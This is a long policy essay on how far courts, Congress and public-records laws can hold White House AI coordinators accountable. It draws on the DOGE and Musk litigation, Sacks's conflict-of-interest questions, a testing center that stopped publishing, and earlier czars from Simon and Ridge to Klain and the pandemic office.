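The entry for the Super Intelligence Force rests on *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), which concerned Ronald Reagan's task force on regulatory relief. Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired the task force, and its members included several Cabinet members who each ran an agency or office with real power. The court still held that the task force itself was not an agency, because as a group its members had no authority except through the president. Clayton's force looks much the same, so someone who wanted its papers might do better to ask the FTC or the federal personnel office for their own copies.

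Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request records written by the NSC and the president's personal staff starting five years after the president leaves office. A president can withhold some kinds of material for up to twelve years. Requests for the files of Biden's NSC technology directorate, whose staff worked on the 2022 chip controls, can therefore begin in January 2030, by which time several generations of frontier models will have been replaced.

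PCAST falls under a different law, which requires committees of outsiders to hold open meetings and release their papers, with exceptions. Its AI study may therefore be easier to follow than the Super Intelligence Force's discussions. But the law covers only the committee's work, so it doesn't apply when a member phones the president.

### Influence without authority

A lawsuit over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led in early 2025, could narrow the public's access further. The watchdog group CREW requested DOGE's records, arguing that DOGE was an agency in practice, whatever its founding order called it. The trial judge found that CREW was likely right and allowed it to gather evidence. An appeals panel supported him, reasoning that the "practical realities" of DOGE's role were decisive, according to the government's *Petition for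 rehearing* (2025).

In June 2025 the Supreme Court disagreed with part of this, writing that whether an entity is an agency "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade". The appeals court then again allowed much of the evidence-gathering, including a sworn deposition of DOGE's acting administrator. *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (Kunzelman, 2026) reported in October that the justices had taken the case a second time.

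The Trump administration wants courts to look only at documents such as statutes, executive orders and charters. Its solicitor general, Sauer (2026), argues in *Reply Brief for Petitioners* that DOGE has issued no binding directives to agencies because it lacks the legal authority to do so. He also argues that questioning advisers to find out whether they are exempt would cause the harm the exemption exists to prevent. He cites a 2016 ruling in which a New York appeals court refused to allow such questioning about the NSC because the NSC's statute settled the matter. CREW replies that Trump has publicly described DOGE as wielding enormous power.

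The justices may not settle what makes an office an agency. The questions before them, as listed in SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Doge Service v. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia*, concern how much evidence a court may order while it decides. Still, the Court's 2025 statement that the ability to persuade doesn't make an office an agency already matters a great deal for AI, because Sacks and Wiles achieved almost everything by persuading people. If persuasion doesn't count, a czar can have as much influence as the president allows without the public having any right to his files.

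There is a decent reason for the rule. Presidents need to hear bad ideas and blunt warnings, and advisers who expect their memos to become public write blander ones. An adviser who thought a model was dangerous, for example, might say so less plainly. The reason is weaker when the adviser deals with companies, because he is then doing more than advising the president.

### What a court can review

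Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside final agency decisions that are unlawful or unreasonable. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not cover a president's decisions. Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House because of how the Commerce Department counted soldiers and other federal employees overseas in the 1990 census. The Court held that the commerce secretary's figures were not a final decision, since they affected nobody until the president sent his own report to Congress. The president's act was final, but he is not an "agency" under the statute. Courts can still consider whether he has violated the Constitution.

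A coordinator's work nearly always ends before a court can step in. If Sacks persuades Trump to postpone an order, there is no agency decision to challenge. If the NSA director designates a model as a "covered frontier model" under the June order, the designation has no legal consequence for anyone, so a judge would probably find nothing final to review either. But a developer can sue over an export letter, as Legion Legaltech did, because Commerce has used a legal power against somebody.

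Informal pressure on companies is also hard to challenge in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued over White House staff who had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court threw the case out by six votes to three because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. The companies were better placed to sue but didn't, and neither did OpenAI when Lutnick asked it to limit GPT-5.6. An outsider who was denied access to that model would face the same difficulty of proving that the government's request had caused the restriction.

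### Musk and the Appointments Clause

Another way to challenge a powerful adviser is to argue that the appointment required Senate confirmation. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president can appoint a principal officer only with that confirmation, but Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers without it. The clause doesn't cover ordinary employees. An officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. Advisers are thought not to exercise such authority.

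Musk's work at DOGE was the first serious test in years of whether the courts can hold a White House adviser to account. He ran DOGE as a special government employee, the same status Sacks had, and boasted online of feeding the US Agency for International Development (USAID) "into the wood chipper". Twenty-six current and former USAID employees and contractors sued in Maryland, where Judge Theodore Chuang found in March 2025 that Musk was probably acting as an officer without Senate confirmation. Ten days later an appeals court suspended that ruling. One of its judges wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional", according to The Hill's *Appeals court enables Musk to resume cuts at USAID*.

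Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dealt with the question in more depth. A group of states sued in her court, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority* records that they dropped their case in December 2025, but several nonprofits carried on. In her March 2026 opinion in *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, she refused to dismiss the nonprofits' claim that DOGE's leader was an officer.

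The government argued that the Appointments Clause could not apply to Musk because he held no office created by law and had no formal power. Chutkan called this argument "extraordinary". It would let a president avoid Senate confirmation by inventing an office and letting its holder take powers that nobody had lawfully given him, so that acting illegally would exempt him from the clause. She also applied the definition of an officer. The position was continuing because DOGE was to last at least 18 months, while Musk could serve only 130 days a year. His authority was significant if, as the nonprofits alleged, he ordered agencies to cancel grants, stop payments and dismiss staff, and they obeyed.

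She distinguished an older case, *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), in which an unconfirmed staff member had planned a whole round of layoffs. Judges upheld them because a properly appointed official had the final say. So an adviser may design a policy, and even run it, as long as somebody with legal authority makes the decision and the adviser doesn't give that person orders.

At that stage Chutkan had to accept the nonprofits' allegations as true, so she decided only that their case could go ahead. She threw out two of their four claims and found that she had no jurisdiction over past grant cancellations and firings. Even if the nonprofits won completely, a final ruling would mostly limit what DOGE's leader could do in future.

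Proving the allegations is also hard. Chuang let the Maryland case proceed, but *Split 4th Circuit Protects Musk, Others From Depositions In USAID Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one that Musk and two other officials need not give depositions for now. Sauer cites that ruling for the principle that a plaintiff needs "extraordinary circumstances" to depose a high-ranking official. The government describes these people as advisers with no authority when the subject is Senate confirmation, and as high-ranking officials when somebody wants to question them. The two descriptions can both be true, since a person can be important and have no legal powers, but together they leave plaintiffs having to prove what an adviser did without being able to question him.

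Some lawyers think the theory that Musk was an officer is wrong. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment argues that he was a "functionary", a Supreme Court term for employees below the rank of officer, who helped carry out decisions Trump had made. No appeals court has yet made a final ruling on the question.

None of these cases would have applied to Sacks, because he is not known to have ordered an agency to do anything, and Trump himself decided to delay the order. Their reasoning would matter more if Congress or a president made the review of frontier models compulsory. The chief of staff's part in choosing which models the review covered would then start to look like significant authority, and a developer would have a good reason to sue.

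Judges have more law to apply when Congress has created the office. Kari Lake, a former television anchor and a Trump ally, took over the duties of chief executive at the agency that runs Voice of America without a Senate vote. In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026), Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that both the Appointments Clause and the federal vacancies law barred her from serving as acting chief, in name or in practice. He did not have to guess how much influence she had, because a statute described the job and the vacancies law listed who could fill it temporarily, and she was not on the list.

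### Sacks's days and his investments

The most frequent complaint about Sacks was that he had conflicts of interest. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the White House or their agency grants a written waiver. Sacks received a waiver for crypto in March 2025, after he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings. He received another for AI later that year. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held in November 2025, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict and said he had followed the rules for special government employees. She said the government's ethics office had told him to sell some kinds of AI investments but not others.

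Eight members of Congress, seven Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders, had by then raised the narrower question of whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit on which his status, and so his pay from Craft, depended. In a letter that Senator Warren's office published on September 17, 2025, they calculated that he had reached the limit on May 29 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked every business day. The letter went out on the administration's 167th business day, so he was within the limit only if he had not worked on at least 37 of those days and hadn't made up for them at weekends.

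It is quite possible that the czar stayed under the 130-day limit, since he was commuting between Washington and California. Craft had already told a newspaper that he was dividing his weeks this way to stay under it, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as czar. But under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial tasks counts toward the limit, wherever he spends it. The senators set an October 1 deadline for a list of the days and an answer on who in the White House was counting them.

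The eight could not compel an answer, because they were all in the minority in Congress and a letter from them has no legal force. An answer showing that he had worked too many days might not have changed much. The ethics office has long advised that the status depends on how many days the government expects someone to work when it appoints him, and that a person who unexpectedly exceeds the limit keeps the status for the rest of that year.

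The White House granted Sacks's waivers and counted the days he worked, and the Justice Department, which answers to the same president, would have had to prosecute any breach. The White House has no inspector general of its own. A nominee to run an agency has to agree with the ethics office which investments to sell, and senators read that agreement before they vote. Rules that strict would probably have kept Sacks out of government. Defenders of his appointment can fairly say that people who understand AI investment tend to hold AI investments themselves.

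The episode with the fewest remedies came after Sacks had left the post. Trump was due to sign an AI order on May 21, 2026, but called it off that day, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The reported draft would have had the government "vet the national security risks" of frontier models. The order Trump signed on June 2 dropped any mention of vetting (binarybreakaway newsletter, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Horizon's account of Sacks's part in the delay is second-hand, and other people in the industry may also have been lobbying.

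If it is true, a venture investor who co-chaired an advisory committee helped delay the government's main response to Mythos. He had no duty that a congressional committee could ask about. FOIA doesn't cover what he said to the president, and no court could review the postponement. The decision was Trump's to make, and he did at least give a reason in public. Voters could judge him for it, provided they knew that a draft had existed and what it said.

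### A testing center that stopped publishing

An agency can also stop publishing its work. CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including one of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in autumn 2025. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The account of the center's informal reporting line to the White House came from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and the PCAST study.

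In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

There is a case for giving the center's testers a direct line to the chief of staff. The June order gave Commerce's standards agency only a consulting role, and a test result is of little use if nobody in authority reads it. With a direct line, testers might get a dangerous finding to the president in an afternoon. The center might also gain standing and money, as supporters hope. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the center no longer publishes, so outsiders could not easily tell.

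Moving the testers would also change who can see their work. While they are at Commerce, their emails fall under FOIA, the department's inspector general can investigate, and Congress can compel the acting director to testify. If they went to OSTP, FOIA would still apply. If they joined the chief of staff's office or the NSC, their new files would become presidential records, closed to the public for years.

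FOIA would not reveal everything even at Commerce. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and classified material, and a report on a model's hacking skills could well contain both. Being part of a department also did not keep the center publishing, because no law required it to. The highway safety agency could not stop releasing crash test results as easily, because it has a legal duty to publish them. If Congress wanted the public to see AI evaluations, it could require their publication in a few lines of statute, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

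### What an agency adds when the president controls it

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners without cause, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected them. Supporters of an AI agency must now assume that the president could fire whoever runs it. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can fire them, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The three dissenting justices thought the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice and left lower courts to work out the consequences. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection on the ground that the Fed has a distinct history, which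 a new AI regulator would lack.

Roberts's argument treats an agency and a White House office alike because both answer to voters through the president. The argument is weak for AI. Voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, a second-term president can't run again, and a company may train several generations of frontier models between elections. If officials mishandled one of those models and kept it secret, voters couldn't take it into account.

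The ruling leaves the rest of the law around an agency untouched. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee, and that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies make decisions. Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority, before a commission acts, which would give the minority party's members some say. But these requirements can also leave an agency unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired a member and left it short of a quorum. If companies needed an AI commission's approval for releases, the loss of its quorum would halt every release. If they didn't, the commission would be unable to stop any.

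The duty to give reasons probably matters most, as another census case shows. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross added a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Trump wanted the question and could have fired Ross at any time. But Ross was using a power that Congress had given to his department, so opponents could sue, and the lawsuit forced the department to release internal emails. These showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that Steve Bannon, then a White House adviser, had put him in touch with someone campaigning for it. In 2019 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Roberts, found the official reason contrived and blocked the question.

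Nobody could have sued Bannon for making an introduction, but his role became public because he had to work through an official who was legally required to explain his decision. If a president's friends pressed an AI regulator to approve a model, their role could become public in the same way, unless Congress had exempted the regulator from judicial review, as it has exempted most export-control decisions.

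A court ruling would come too late to stop a bad release. The citizenship case took about fifteen months, while Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June 2026 and the government's review of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days. The ruling would matter for the next release, because an official who expects his emails to be read in court has a reason to turn down the phone call.

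## What happened to earlier White House czars

Presidents were putting one trusted person in charge of an urgent problem long before AI became a concern. In energy and homeland security, a department took over from a White House office within a few years, which advocates of an agency can cite as support. Defenders of coordination can cite Ron Klain, Barack Obama's Ebola coordinator in 2014, whom many people consider a success. The pandemic office that Congress created in 2022 is evidence against the view that a coordinator mainly needs a statute.

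### Energy, 1973 to 1977

Richard Nixon created three White House energy offices in 1973. He set up the first in April and replaced it in June with an Energy Policy Office under John Love, a former governor of Colorado. In October, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it had helped Israel in that month's war. Time quoted a government energy official who called Love "a pleasant guy who just doesn't want to make a decision". Love resigned on December 3, and the next day Nixon created the Federal Energy Office under William Simon, the deputy Treasury secretary.

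The press called both men energy czars, but Simon had legal powers that Love had mostly lacked. A week before Simon's appointment, Nixon had signed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which required the president to allocate the country's oil and control its price. Nixon delegated that job to the new office, which by January had rules for allocating everything from propane to aviation fuel (Anders 1980, *The Federal Energy Administration*). Simon took staff from the Treasury, the Interior Department and the Cost of Living Council, and tax inspectors who stayed on the Internal Revenue Service's payroll enforced his rules. By April 1974 his White House office was a regulator with almost 2,500 employees, about 1,000 of them in ten regional offices.

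Simon probably deserves little credit for the end of the crisis. Arab governments lifted the embargo in March 1974 after negotiating with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The Nixon Foundation calls the winter rough but "manageable". Many economists think Simon's rules made the lines at gas stations longer by sending fuel where people had bought it in 1972 rather than where drivers needed it.

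In May 1974 Nixon signed a law that turned the office into the Federal Energy Administration and authorized the new agency for two years. Simon's staff formed its core. The agency nearly collapsed within months. Its head, John Sawhill, resigned that October after proposing a higher gasoline tax, and President Gerald Ford's new energy council, chaired by the interior secretary, took over much of the policymaking. But Congress then gave the agency more work, including the strategic petroleum reserve, and extended its authorization. Jimmy Carter merged it into the Department of Energy, which opened on October 1, 1977.

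Congress had already given the president a regulator's powers, and it created the agency in 1974 to give the people using them a firmer legal basis, not because coordination had failed. The oil controls lasted until Ronald Reagan ended them in January 1981, nearly seven years after the embargo, which lends some support to Dean Ball's worry that institutions outlive the problem they were built for.

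### Tom Ridge's office

George W. Bush announced an Office of Homeland Security nine days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and put Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, in charge of it. Bush's order of October 8 told Ridge to coordinate the agencies that dealt with terrorism, of which Ridge counted more than 46. He could also review their budgets and tell OMB how much money he thought they needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2004) found no sign that he ever tried to change an agency's budget. Plans called for a staff of 186, with 170 of them on loan.

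Ridge could get practical things done when no Cabinet member objected. He kept a Coast Guard cutter in New York harbor, and after the anthrax letters he found money for the Postal Service to buy machines that irradiate mail. His larger ideas did worse. In December 2001 his aides proposed merging the agencies that guard the border, and opponents included five Cabinet departments. The Pentagon suspended its air patrols over New York City without consulting him. A Pentagon official explained that the department told Ridge's office about decisions but not recommendations.

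Ridge's refusal to testify made things worse. Senator Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, wanted him to explain a $38 billion request for domestic security. The White House replied that Ridge had no operational or budgetary authority, according to Fox News' *Byrd Renews Effort for Ridge to Testify*. He did lack that authority, which was a good reason to doubt that he could do the job. In April 2002 the head of GAO complained that the office had not handed over information that only it had (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2002). A New York Times editorial argued that Ridge had lost his fights with the departments partly because he had built no support in Congress.

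That same month, a small group that included Ridge began secretly drafting a plan for a new department, and Bush announced it on June 6. Ridge could now testify because he was arguing for a bill. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002, and Ridge became the department's first secretary in January. His old White House office soon had little to do, and it was gone from the president's budget by fiscal 2005.

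The Congressional Research Service compared Ridge with James Byrnes, a coordinator who had succeeded. Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, ran the Office of War Mobilization for Franklin Roosevelt from May 1943. Roosevelt's order let him issue directives that agencies had to carry out, and nobody doubted that the president would back him. Byrnes kept a small staff and left planning and operations to the agencies.

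Herman Somers, a political scientist who had worked on that staff, later drew seven principles from the experience. He thought a coordinator should cover every agency, employ no more than about 25 people besides clerks, and stay out of running anything. He also thought it undesirable for a coordinator to have statutory powers or answer to Congress. This is the most helpful precedent for defenders of White House coordination, but Byrnes was coordinating wartime agencies that could ration goods and tell factories what to make. Congress was uneasy about how much discretion he had, and in 1944 it put his office into law, with Senate confirmation and a two-year term. The office closed at the end of 1946, when its work was done.

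Creating a department did not solve the problems of homeland security either. In 2005 the Federal Emergency Management Agency, by then part of the Department of Homeland Security that Ridge had led, handled Hurricane Katrina badly. Bush had his White House staff investigate, and their report made 125 recommendations, according to a member of that staff writing in The Daily Signal.

### Ron Klain and Ebola

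Obama named Klain as Ebola coordinator on October 17, 2014, days after two nurses in Dallas had caught the disease from a patient. Klain, a lawyer and former chief of staff to Vice President Joe Biden, had no medical background. ABC News reported that Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, was already coordinating the response and that Obama chose Klain under mounting political pressure. Klain agreed to serve 130 days (Quinn 2014, *Ebola Czar to Leave White House in February*).

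Ebola coordinator Ron Klain had no legal powers, but he coordinated agencies that had many. Federal health officials could trace contacts and quarantine travelers, the Agency for International Development had a disaster team in West Africa, and Obama had ordered troops to Liberia a month before Klain's appointment. The White House asked Congress for $6.2 billion in emergency money, and Klain lobbied for it in public, according to KFF's *Ebola Coordinator Klain Urges Congress To Approve Emergency Funding*. In December Congress approved about $5.4 billion.

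BRINK's *Inside the U.S. Fight to End Ebola* called the effort "a resounding success", while the former Bush aide in The Daily Signal called Klain ineffective. It is hard to tell how much difference he made, because within a week of his appointment doctors had diagnosed the last case found in the United States and infections in Liberia had started to fall. He may have done the most good by calming people down and getting the money through Congress, which are both part of a coordinator's job.

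The White House official who led the review of the Ebola response warned in Majalla that the American and international systems would risk collapse in a worse outbreak. One weakness was funding. According to an article from the AAMC, the medical colleges' association, a president can send help after a hurricane under a standing law, but that law doesn't cover epidemics, so he has to ask Congress for money each time. Ebola spreads slowly enough that Klain could wait for Congress to answer.

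### The pandemic office

Obama's White House later set up a unit on the National Security Council staff to prepare for the next epidemic. Trump disbanded it in 2018 and drew heavy criticism for this when Covid arrived. In December 2022, Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law so that no president could abolish it.

The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* set up a weak office. The director's primary function is to give advice and support coordination, and the Senate doesn't vote on the appointment. The director may hire up to 25 people but doesn't have to hire any, and agencies can choose whether to share information with the office. The section provides no money. Goodman reports in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* that Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general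 who became the first director in July 2023, estimated that doing everything the law asked would cost about $6.8 million, which Congress never set aside. He relied on people whose home agencies kept paying them. At its peak the office had between 15 and a little over 20 staff.

The White House pandemic office helped coordinate the response when bird flu appeared in dairy cattle in March 2024. Its director, Paul Friedrichs, held daily calls so that the health and farm agencies worked from the same facts, and his team wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Six of the staff were still there when Trump returned in January 2025. All had left by the end of June, according to a former leader of the office writing in Think Global Health. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law, told Goodman that a president can't dismantle an agency Congress has set up. The office emptied without being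 dismantled, because the borrowed staff returned to their agencies and Trump appointed no director to replace them.

The pandemic office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Congo, the White House borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to lead it. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one" (*The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*). On November 30 Brenner became acting head of the FDA (ABC News, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*, 2026), so the office has either lost its only known official or has to share her with a very large agency.

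The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* fairly credits Trump with ending a split in biodefense work by moving pandemic work from a separate office into the NSC, which already handled other biodefense work. But it also faults him for leaving too few people to do either. As many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, and at times since then nobody has worked on it exclusively, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND.

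That vacancy matters for frontier AI because developers worry that their models could help someone make a pathogen. The revised rules on screening DNA orders had still not been issued a year after Trump's deadline. A White House official said the administration was strengthening a Biden policy that had been inadequate despite the staff who worked on it. He may be right about the old policy, but laboratories and DNA suppliers were still waiting for the new one. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in leading on biosecurity over nearly 30 years and six administrations.

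The drug czar's office, by contrast, has lasted since 1988 with its own appropriation and a say in other agencies' budgets. A statute seems to protect a coordinator mainly when it also provides money and imposes duties on other agencies.

### What scholars have found

Political scientists have studied czars less than one might expect given how often presidents appoint them. The most relevant work is *The Policy Czar Debate* (2012), in which Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos judged the results of Obama's czars "a mixed bag" and concluded that the political and organizational drawbacks had outweighed the benefits. They thought resistance to czars had grown so strong that presidents should stop using them, at least so prominently. That conclusion partly reflects the politics of Obama's first term. Sacks and Clayton also drew criticism, but few senators in the president's own party pressed the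 issue.

Vaughn and Villalobos argue in *Czars in the White House* that presidents create czars to cope with partisan polarization and a complicated government. If so, czars tend to get problems that ordinary government processes are already handling badly, and a poor record may partly reflect the difficulty of the work. Czars are also hard to count because people use the term differently. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people use "czar" as shorthand for a long title and others use it to suggest that the White House is gathering power.

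Government Executive's *Further Thoughts on Czars* (2009) offered the simpler rule that a czar suits a problem that is "limited in duration" and needs someone's full attention. Its example was the rescue of the car industry. Steven Rattner, whom the press called the car czar, led a Treasury team that took General Motors and Chrysler through bankruptcy in 2009, using money Congress had approved to rescue the banks. He left after about five months.

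These cases are too few to prove a rule. People remember them because a crisis made them famous, and nobody has a good list of the czars who quietly did well or never mattered. Large crises also lead to both czars and new agencies, so creating a department after a czar does not necessarily reflect on his performance. Luck also affected the outcomes, since diplomats ended the embargo and Ebola barely spread in America. Still, the cases differ in ways that help explain their outcomes.

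| Coordinator | Did the task end? | Agencies underneath | Money | President's backing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Byrnes, 1943 | Yes, with the war | Sweeping wartime powers | Ample | Complete | Statutory office, closed in 1946 |
| William Simon, 1973 | The embargo did; energy policy did not | His own office had regulatory power | Ample staff | Strong | Agency in 1974, department in 1977 |
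| Tom Ridge, 2001 | No | Strong, but rivals to each other | Could only comment on budgets | Personal access, but lost many disputes | Department in 2002 |
| Ron Klain, 2014 | Yes | Health and disaster agencies with legal powers | About $5.4 billion from Congress | Strong, for a few months | Post ended |
| Pandemic office, 2023 | No | Health agencies with legal powers | None of its own | Faded with a new president | Empty by mid-2025 |

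### Frontier AI against the same conditions

Overseeing frontier AI has no end date, because each new generation of models needs testing. Some parts of the work do end, such as the review of a single model or the Super Intelligence Force's study, and a czar can handle those well. If a model caused an emergency, the president would probably want a czar like Klain.

But the agencies Clayton can call on have much less power than the ones Klain relied on. Health officials could quarantine a traveler, while Commerce has testers who depend on companies' goodwill and an export bureau with doubtful power over chatbots. Clayton's position is closer to John Love's in the summer of 1973, before Congress passed the allocation act, than to Simon's that winter. The exception is biological risk, where health and security agencies have relevant powers, though no single agency has ever been responsible for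 biosecurity and several have lost expertise. A well-staffed coordinator might do more good there than in any other part of AI policy.

Money should be the easiest condition to meet, since AI testing on the British scale would cost a tiny fraction of what Congress spent on Ebola. But a coordinator can't appropriate money. Klain got billions because voters were frightened and Congress agreed to pay, and neither Trump nor Congress has so far tried to do the same for Commerce's testers.

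The president's attention is harder to judge. Ridge worked a few steps from the Oval Office and still lost to Cabinet members, so a coordinator needs the president's support as well as access. Somers wrote that the coordinator's office "is empty of power without presidential backing". Trump left the AI czar's job vacant for six months and then filled it after a summer of incidents, which resembles the cycle in biosecurity. He has also given Clayton two other jobs. Somers warned that a coordinator who runs an operating organization soon becomes just another agency head. Other departments may also come to see Clayton as a representative of the spy agencies.

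If Congress creates an AI regulator, the older cases suggest how it might start. Simon's staff became the core of the energy agency, and Ridge became the first head of the homeland security department. The Super Intelligence Force has little to hand over, since all four of its leaders run something else, so the natural starting point would be Commerce's testers. The timing may matter more. Congress gave Nixon power over oil about six weeks after the embargo began, and created the homeland security department 14 months after the September 11 attacks. It acted quickly because the damage was already obvious. The administration drafted its plan for the department in secret in about six weeks, without involving the agencies it was about to merge.
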